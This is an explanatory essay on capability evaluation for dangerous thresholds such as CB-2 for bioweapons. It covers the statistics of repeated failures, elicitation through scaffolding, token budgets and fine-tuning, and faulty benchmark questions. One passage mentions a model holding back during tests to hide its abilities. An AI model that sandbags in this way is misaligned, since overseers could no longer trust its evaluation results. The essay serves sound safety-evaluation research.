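# Can a weaker evaluator certify that a task is beyond a stronger model?

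## What does it mean to say that a task is beyond a model?

Capability evaluation tests what AI models can and cannot do. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests, and they sometimes need to show that a model cannot do something. For example, if a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can help build a weapon, it has to show that its model cannot do so if it leaves those safeguards off. The evaluator (the person, institute or model that sets a test and judges the result) may be worse than the tested model at the tasks in the test. It is an open question whether such an evaluator can certify that a task is beyond the model, meaning provide evidence that justifies others in relying on that conclusion.

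Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1. Its safety policy includes a threshold called CB-2, for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to take a new weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Almost nobody who tests the model could do that work, and nobody could responsibly carry out all of it as a test, so Anthropic relied partly on proxy tasks. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Seven of the nine participants called the task impossible without the model. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing weak novel ideas, poor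 strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert in Anthropic's tests had rated a model's help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist.

Such judgments have become harder to make. Anthropic wrote that the CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 was much less clear than for previous models. In similar exercises with Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Anthropic again placed the model below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it.

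### Four claims of rising strength

"The model cannot do it" may stand for any of four claims:

1. The model failed this attempt.
2. The model fails reliably in this set-up, with these prompts, these tools and this much computation.
3. The model would fail under any affordable elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, through better prompts and tools, repeated attempts, more computation or further training.
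4. No system of its kind could succeed.

A failed attempt does not by itself show that a task is beyond a model, because the failure may have nothing to do with ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists causes such as unstable output, ambiguous wording in the question, and software that misreads a correct answer, and therefore treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

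A well-run test can show that a model reliably fails in one set-up. A safety policy needs the claim about elicitation, because people who want a weapon will use whatever set-up works best. "Affordable" then has to mean affordable to those people. CB-2 speaks of a well-resourced team, which could work for far more than 16 hours, so Anthropic had to infer from failures with limited resources that the model would also fail with much greater ones.

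Showing that a task is impossible for a whole class of systems requires a mathematical proof. That kind of impossibility can't apply to CB-2, because the threshold describes work that a few human specialists can already do.

### What a capability is

All but the weakest of these claims depend on what it means for a model to be able to do something. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, reach their definition by correcting simpler ones. One correction is to require reliable success over a range of tasks. If one success were enough, a program that output random words would have almost every capability, because it has some chance of producing any given text.

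It seems enough, though, for the model to succeed reliably under some set of conditions, even if it fails under others. An expert who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery keeps that ability in a badly lit room. For a language model, the conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing each next word, and even how software splits the text into units before the model processes it. Harding and Sharadin cite work in which changing only this last step significantly improved results on a test of abstract reasoning.

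A model instructed to answer "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right without adding. To rule out such cases, Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Trying" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a mind. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. Evaluators can check this by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Evaluators discard the outputs that fail this check and look for reliable success among the rest. If no set of conditions produces reliable success, the model lacks the capability.

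The rule about discarding outputs matters most for dangerous tasks, because developers train models to refuse them and a refusal is not an attempt. Anthropic found that refusals lowered its results on several biological tests, so it took some scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained against giving harmful answers. Harding and Sharadin would call that version a different model, since they identify a model by its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. But they accept that success after a little retraining is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability.

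They raise an objection to their own definition. If training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, many people would say it had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and the definition would then credit it with the capability. One possible repair is to require that an action that would lead to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a fair probability of taking it.

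The unrepaired definition looks safer when the task involves weapons. Harding and Sharadin note that further training easily undoes training of this kind, so anyone who obtained the model's parameters might bring the behaviour back. But the objection does expose a practical problem. If a model never tries, the evaluator discards every output and has no evidence about what would happen if it did try.

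The definition also separates a model from the product built around it. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the model still has the capability, and only the model and filter together lack it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone. Someone who tests Fable and gets no help with a dangerous task learns something about its safeguards, but still doesn't know whether the task is beyond the model.

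### Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

A model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under *some* set of conditions. A single success can prove that it has the capability, but proving that it doesn't requires ruling out reliable success under *every* set of conditions, which no single observation can do.

A success counts only if it shows real ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing one test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not prove its absence. A model may have guessed, or may have seen the answer in training. But nobody writes a long working program by luck, and an evaluator can guard against memory by setting a fresh task. If a set-up has worked but may be unreliable, the evaluator needs to run it more times. Harding and Sharadin point out that with some harmful tasks, it may be worrying enough that the model succeeds in any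 situation at all.

Failure is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than success is. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a false-belief test, which asks what a person with mistaken information will think or do. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one, and an evaluator who reads only the written answers will miss this. Repeating the test puts a statistical limit on how often the model succeeds in that format, but does not rule out success in another.

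METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced models, encountered this asymmetry in June 2026. It tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's capability. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, which showed that it could do them. But METR (2026) reported that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone. It still thought Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend across earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had seen, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success. METR (2026) was "uncertain" about Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Both statements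 are expert opinions given with some doubt rather than measurements of the models' limits.

### Benchmarks, scores and human baselines

Much of the evidence for claims about capability comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, usually fixed in advance, with a rule for marking the answers. A score sums up the marks, often as the share of correct answers. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people achieved on the same tasks. On one of Anthropic's tests, a set of virology questions that include images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

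Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is the starting point of an inference, and that the inference presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. They found that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. A score also depends on the set-up in which the model is tested, and the virology test provides a small example. Anthropic updated the test to support the settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard differences of this size as meaningful, which seems right.

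Human baselines also depend on how the test is set up. People often get instructions and practice trials, while models may be given the same questions without worked examples. Such a comparison can make the model look less capable than it is.

Benchmark tasks also differ from what people will ask of the model in use, which Harding and Sharadin call an operationalisation gap. Anthropic, for example, tests whether models can design DNA fragments that get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. It is increasingly concerned that good results on this test are weak evidence that the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

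Some capabilities may never have a good benchmark. Harding and Sharadin's examples include capabilities that most people lack, and so understand poorly, and capabilities that would be dangerous to create in a model. Designing a new biological weapon fits both descriptions. Anthropic ran two automated tests related to CB-2, one with a baseline from 57 people, but human testers reported most of the weaknesses it cites in Mythos 5.1. Such testers can disagree widely. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

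### What makes an evaluator weaker

A weaker evaluator is one that could not do the tasks as well as the tested model. It may have less skill, have less time, or not know the right answers, and it can have one of these disadvantages without the others. For example, an examiner with an answer key can mark an exam that he would fail. In the crop exercise, most participants could not have finished without Mythos 5.1, yet the plant specialists among them noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. These specialists were slower than the model but knew more about one part of the subject. Less skill can still be a handicap. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

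In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) turn this dependence on the evaluator into a definition. They borrow from the theory of pseudorandomness, in which a sequence is random enough for a given observer if that observer cannot tell it from a truly random one. For example, a coin toss is a fair way to decide who goes first if the opponent relies on eyesight, but not if the opponent has sensors and a fast computer and can work out how the coin will land.

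In their framework an evaluator *e* puts a series of questions to a model *g*, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. At the end *e* either accepts *g* as showing the ideal behaviour, *μ*, or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell the two apart is the difference

|Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts *μ*]|.

If the difference is no greater than a small number *ε*, the evaluator cannot distinguish the model from the ideal at that level. The full definition concerns the procedures that train models and evaluators from examples. A training procedure is "pseudointelligent" with respect to a class of evaluators if, with high probability, the evaluator it faces cannot distinguish the resulting model from the ideal. A claim of ability is therefore always relative to who was checking. The relevant resources include the number of examples the model and the evaluator each learn from,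 the computation used to train each, and the computation available for asking, answering and judging. Murty and colleagues conclude that the resources used for evaluation should grow with those used for models, though they leave open how much evaluation a given model requires.

The formula implies that a verdict of failure is evidence about the model only if the evaluator would probably have accepted a success. An evaluator who cannot recognise a good answer may reject everything, including the ideal answer. Both probabilities and their difference are then close to zero, so the rejections carry no information about the model.

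The crop exercise shows that a small difference can be hard to interpret. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with plant specialists from those of teams without them, and the strongest generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The model may have brought the generalists nearly up to the specialists' level. Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise took this view, though they still gave the specialists a modest edge. The graders may instead have missed differences that a better judge would have seen, and five teams provide little evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

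## What does a model's failure at a task show?

Suppose that an evaluator can recognise a success, and that a model has failed every attempt at a task. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of attempts. If the model succeeds at each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate:

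1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. A model with a success rate above the limit would have had a better than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures put the limit at about 26%, and 300 put it at about 1%. The evaluator needs no skill at the task to work this out. It only has to recognise a success and pay for the attempts.

Even a limit of 1% allows a success rate at which 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. In general, the limit after *n* failures is the rate at which another *n* attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The evaluator therefore cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, that someone who makes *n* more attempts will very probably succeed.

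| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 14% |
| 29,200 | 0.010% | 5% |

To bring the chance in the last column down to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the other person might make. This assumes the other person can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but someone with 500 untested plans for a weapon, one of them sound, still has to find the sound one.

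### Which attempts can be counted together

Few evaluators can run thousands of attempts at one task, so they may want to pool attempts at different tasks. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) advises them to decide what they are counting before they pool. Suppose a model fails ten times at each of 30 tasks. The 300 failures put an upper limit of about 1% on its average success rate across the tasks, but the limit for any single task is still 26%. The model could succeed a quarter of the time at one task and never at the others, and its average would still be below 1%. The average is therefore the wrong measure if success at that one task is enough to do harm.

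Attempts at a single task may also be linked. If they all use the same misleading prompt or broken tool, 300 failures may provide little more evidence than one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, linked attempts are less likely than independent ones to include a success. Long runs of failure are therefore more common than the formula assumes, so the limit it gives is too low. Evaluators can reduce the problem by varying the prompts and tools, but the limit then applies to the mixture of set-ups, not to the best one.

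Testing more tasks does not make up for making few attempts at each. Singh and Singh (2026) analyse pass@*k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With one attempt per task, an evaluator learns only the average success rate. An average of 10% could mean that the model has a 10% chance at every task, in which case repeated attempts will eventually solve them all. It could also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. With *n* attempts per task, an evaluator learns the share of tasks solved within *n* attempts. Adding tasks usually won't determine the share that more attempts would solve, but the evaluator can still bound it. Leaving sampling error aside, if 90% of tasks are still unsolved after *n* attempts each, then between 35% and 90% will be unsolved after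 ten times as many.

Singh and Singh used data published by Brown and colleagues in 2024, in which Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each task. They asked what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per task could have concluded about the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Even with unlimited tasks, that share was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. For example, one model solved a school mathematics problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts. Sixteen attempts at that problem would all fail 98% of the time, but 1,000 attempts would include at least one success 73% of the time.

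On 87 of 140 programming-contest tasks, the larger Llama model failed all 10,000 attempts. Its true success rate on any one of them could still be anywhere from zero to 0.03%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that a very low but nonzero rate can be a barrier in practice, because the budget or time runs out before the model succeeds.

Statisticians can forecast the results of many attempts from a few if they assume a particular spread of difficulty among the tasks. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) developed one such method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. When Singh and Singh tried such forecasts on the Llama data, the forecasts overestimated the number of remaining failures in three of the four cases, which would make a model look weaker than it was. In the fourth, they underestimated it by a factor of at least 85.

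### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns the claim that a model lacks a capability into a formal statistical test. The evaluator first chooses a success rate at which the capability would matter. The test assumes that the model reaches this rate, and the evaluator may reject that assumption only if the model succeeds rarely enough in a large enough number of trials. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever claims that the model can't do the task.

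The test also needs enough power, meaning a high enough chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%, an evaluator can require it to fail all of 299 trials. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will do so only 74% of the time. If the evaluator instead runs 473 trials and allows one success, the test keeps the same confidence and clears this model 92% of the time.

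When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to rule out success rates above the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, a model that fails all twenty trials could still have a success rate of almost 14%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test. After each trial, the evaluator calculates how probable the results so far would be at a dangerous success rate and at a safe one, and stops when the ratio of the two passes a limit fixed in advance. If the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a related method that stops testing a question once the estimate is precise enough. In an evaluation with 200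 questions and ten rounds, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The method stops less readily with weak models, for which rare successes matter most, so it will probably remove fewer trials when evaluators want to show that a capability is absent.

An evaluator who tests for many capabilities is also more likely to rule out at least one of them wrongly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for this. Under the simplest correction, 95% confidence across ten capabilities requires 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed at the 1% threshold from 299 to 528.

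### What a better set-up can change

All these limits apply only to the set-up that the evaluator tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. More trials in the first set-up would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

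Researchers knew about such gains well before the current models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use tools, asking it to reason step by step, or picking the best of many answers. It expresses each gain as the increase in training computation that would have improved the score by the same amount. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Most of the methods were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Any extra training they required typically used less than 1% of the original computation.

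Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and were not highly confident in the individual estimates. Many of the gains were also limited to one kind of task. Several of these methods are now routine, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists tool use, scaffolding and choosing among several answers as standard techniques.

Evaluators can also let the model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, five times per task and condition. Each attempt was limited to between 5 million and 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, depending on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7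 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, rose by only 0.3 points.

Models also did better when they could submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. As with the hacker and the weapon plans, repeated attempts help most when someone can check the results.

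Computer security shows some of the largest effects of a larger token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and saw no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to obtain these gains.

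AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) expresses the effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. For instance, one simulated network attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI concludes that if a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on its capability. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget may increasingly underestimate new models.

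### What a little training can reveal

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, to train a small mathematics model on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems.

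One problem can hardly have taught the model that much mathematics, and the model could probably solve that problem before training. In another run, the model improved greatly after training on a problem about wind pressure on a sail, even though the answer it was rewarded for was slightly wrong. With some other problems, the gain may have come mainly from correcting the format of the model's answers. In either case, the original 36% understated what the model could do.

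In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. *Bits That Count* (2026) suggests a way to tell whether training has brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. Bringing out an ability takes far less information, sometimes only one example. If a model's score jumps after so little training, the model probably already had the ability when it failed earlier.

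In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models with hidden abilities and then tried to recover those abilities. Fine-tuning worked best, and putting worked examples in the prompt worked reasonably well. A model might also hold back during a test, in which case its failures would be poor evidence of what it can do.

Failure after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of inability than failure after prompting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use such failure in an "inability argument". A team of testers lists ways in which people or AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and designs simpler tasks that a model would have to manage first. The developer must then show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning for them. Clymer and colleagues consider this strong evidence if the model was trained on demonstrations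 of correct work, at least for the methods that the demonstrations cover. They give less weight to failure after reinforcement learning.

This is a problem for a weaker evaluator because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can demonstrate work that no human can do. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to check results, but the model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, almost every training problem they tried improved the score considerably, except those on which the model rarely earned a reward. So the best evidence that a model can't do a task is available for tasks that people can already do, and is harder to get for tasks beyond the evaluator's own ability.

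### Failure within a budget

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot set upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to know that an evaluator has found the best elicitation. But they accept that tests could in principle assess the risk of misuse. A criminal has to elicit the capability too, so evaluators only need to be better at elicitation than the criminal. The evaluators can then make a bounded claim that the model succeeded less often than a stated rate with a given number of tokens and attempts, a given set of tools and a given amount of fine-tuning.

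Evaluators and regulators have begun to take account of the effort that goes into eliciting a model's capabilities. AISI uses elicitation experiments to judge what attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power could get from a model. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers would state which results would rule a capability out, how they elicited the model's performance, how many runs they did and how uncertain the results are. Without these details, a reader cannot tell how hard the developers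 tried to elicit a capability before reporting a negative result.

The cost of a bounded claim depends on how many attempts it has to cover. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average in early 2026, so 300 attempts would cost about $3,000. If all of them failed, an attacker with the same set-up could expect to pay at least $1,000 per success, which might deter a vandal but would not deter a state. At the same price, an attacker could make 500 attempts for $5,000. To show that a success in those 500 attempts is unlikely, the evaluator would need 29,200 failures, which would cost about $290,000 for one task in one set-up.

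The evaluator can conclude more from a failure if extra effort has stopped helping. METR (2026) notes that a score at a fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if scores level off early, but is less useful if they keep rising. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as the budget grows. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can also level off because of a time limit or because the software handles long records badly.

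A bounded claim can also stop being true. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, or someone steals them, attackers can do the same and may have more time. Computation also gets cheaper, so an attack that is too expensive today may be affordable later. The claim also does not cover a model that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart think such a model might use abilities that its evaluators failed to elicit.

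### What a safety margin adds

A safety margin allows for elicitation methods that the evaluator has missed or that someone will invent later. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. The evaluator then tests the model on easier tasks, and success on those triggers the measures.

The margin is useful only if it is larger than the gain that better elicitation could bring before the next test. Suppose an evaluator thinks only hacking tasks of 8 hours or more are dangerous, and finds that a model can reliably manage 2-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens. This looks like a fourfold margin. But in AISI's figures, raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task a model could manage about sevenfold, which would have used up the margin without any new scaffold or training.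 Clymer and colleagues say developers could argue that improvements in scaffolding will be too small to make the model dangerous, or that they will monitor such improvements and reassess the model.

The argument also depends on models learning easier tasks first. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* relies on this in proposing to test only the easiest of the dangerous actions, since a model that fails at those is very likely to fail at harder ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model could learn the easier skill and the dangerous one at the same time. AISI has also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests, which suggests that different tasks are hard for different models.

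AISI considers its template a good argument for models with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. When a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous ones, the verdict can hold even if the evaluator failed to elicit some of the model's ability. Once a model can do those easier tasks, the evaluator has to test close to the dangerous level, where even a small improvement in elicitation could change the verdict.

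## When a model fails, how can one tell a hard task from a broken test?

A model may also fail because the test is broken. The answer key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous or have no solution, or the marking software may reject correct work. Neither more attempts nor better elicitation will fix this. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer 300 times in a row will be marked wrong every time.

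Such errors become more likely as questions get harder, because fewer people can check them. Almost any adult can check the answers to a school arithmetic test. The research group Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, writes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that a typical problem takes a specialist in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours and the hardest take days.

### Why hard tests collect faulty questions

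Test-makers who want hard questions often keep the ones that current models get wrong. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys. Models correctly answer 90% of the 950 sound questions and never match a wrong key. The filter then removes 855 sound questions and keeps the other 95, along with all 50 faulty ones. Of the 145 questions kept, 34% are faulty. The problem gets worse as models improve:

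| Share of sound questions that models answer | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the test | Highest score for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% | 66% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% | 28% |

In general, if a share *e* of the drafts is faulty and models answer a share *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share of the finished test is

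*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

The last column matters for safety policies. If a developer promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored 70% on the 145 questions, even a perfect model would not trigger them.

The same formula applies to a model's failures on an unfiltered test. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong and the model can answer 90% of the sound questions, 34% of its failures are due to the keys. If it can answer 98%, the figure is 72%. An evaluator can therefore infer less from a single failure when the model is better.

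*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a filter of this kind. Contributors first put their questions to leading models, and a question could go forward only if the models failed to answer it correctly. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions for human review. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

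### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported an apparent upper limit on the abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They gave the models four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

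The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four puzzles. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

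Critics soon found that some of the puzzles were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) sets out when River Crossing has a solution. A boat that holds four or more people can get any number of pairs across, but a two-person boat can get at most three pairs across, and a three-person boat at most five. Apple's boat held three people in the larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs had no solution. The simulator could check whether a list of moves obeyed the rules, but not whether a solution existed, so it counted every attempt at an impossible puzzle as a failure by the model.

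A second objection concerned the length of the answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiment failed to separate reasoning from "typing". The Tower of Hanoi prompt asked models to list every move, both while reasoning and in the final answer. If a move takes about ten tokens, two full lists need about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks, which is over the limit, and about 655,000 for 15.

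Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but they defended their main finding. Models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. By the same estimate, two full lists of moves for eight disks need only about 5,000 tokens, so the token limit can't explain those failures. The first wrong move also came early, typically around move 40 of 255. Most models failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

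Some critics blamed the number of moves instead. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without error 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Accuracy would collapse even though the model was equally good at every step. Shojaee and colleagues replied with a test in which DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most probable next token, which removes the randomness from its answers. Its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because mistakes can accumulate even without randomness. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the other results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost perfectly. If it had made an error every 40 moves or so, as the typical failure with eight disks suggests, it would have failed about half of the 31-move puzzles too.

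The revised paper therefore still shows that these models failed reliably on solvable puzzles in one set-up, but not that the puzzles were beyond them in every set-up. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built from language models completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted the models for one move at a time, gave them the strategy, and used votes among repeated answers to remove errors.

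That system took over much of the planning and memory that Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test. They had also deliberately ruled out tools, because a model could have written a short program to solve the puzzle. Ruling out tools is reasonable in a study of how models reason, but not in a test of what a model could help someone do.

### What audits of hard benchmarks have found

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own AI tools, it found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key said oganesson, but only five atoms of it have ever been made, and it is predicted to be a solid. FutureHouse blamed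 the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

The exam's makers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. An error rate of only 3% to 5% across the 70,000 attempts could produce these numbers, if all the faulty questions were among the 13,000 that the models failed and reviewers removed none of them.

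In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later checked all 2,500 questions. They combined reviews by outside experts, eight attempts at each question by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for others, and 1,143 of these passed a second check. In some of the repaired questions only the explanation was wrong, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answer keys. The remaining 689 questions, or 28%, stayed unresolved because they needed unusual assumptions or rarer expertise, or because experts could not agree.

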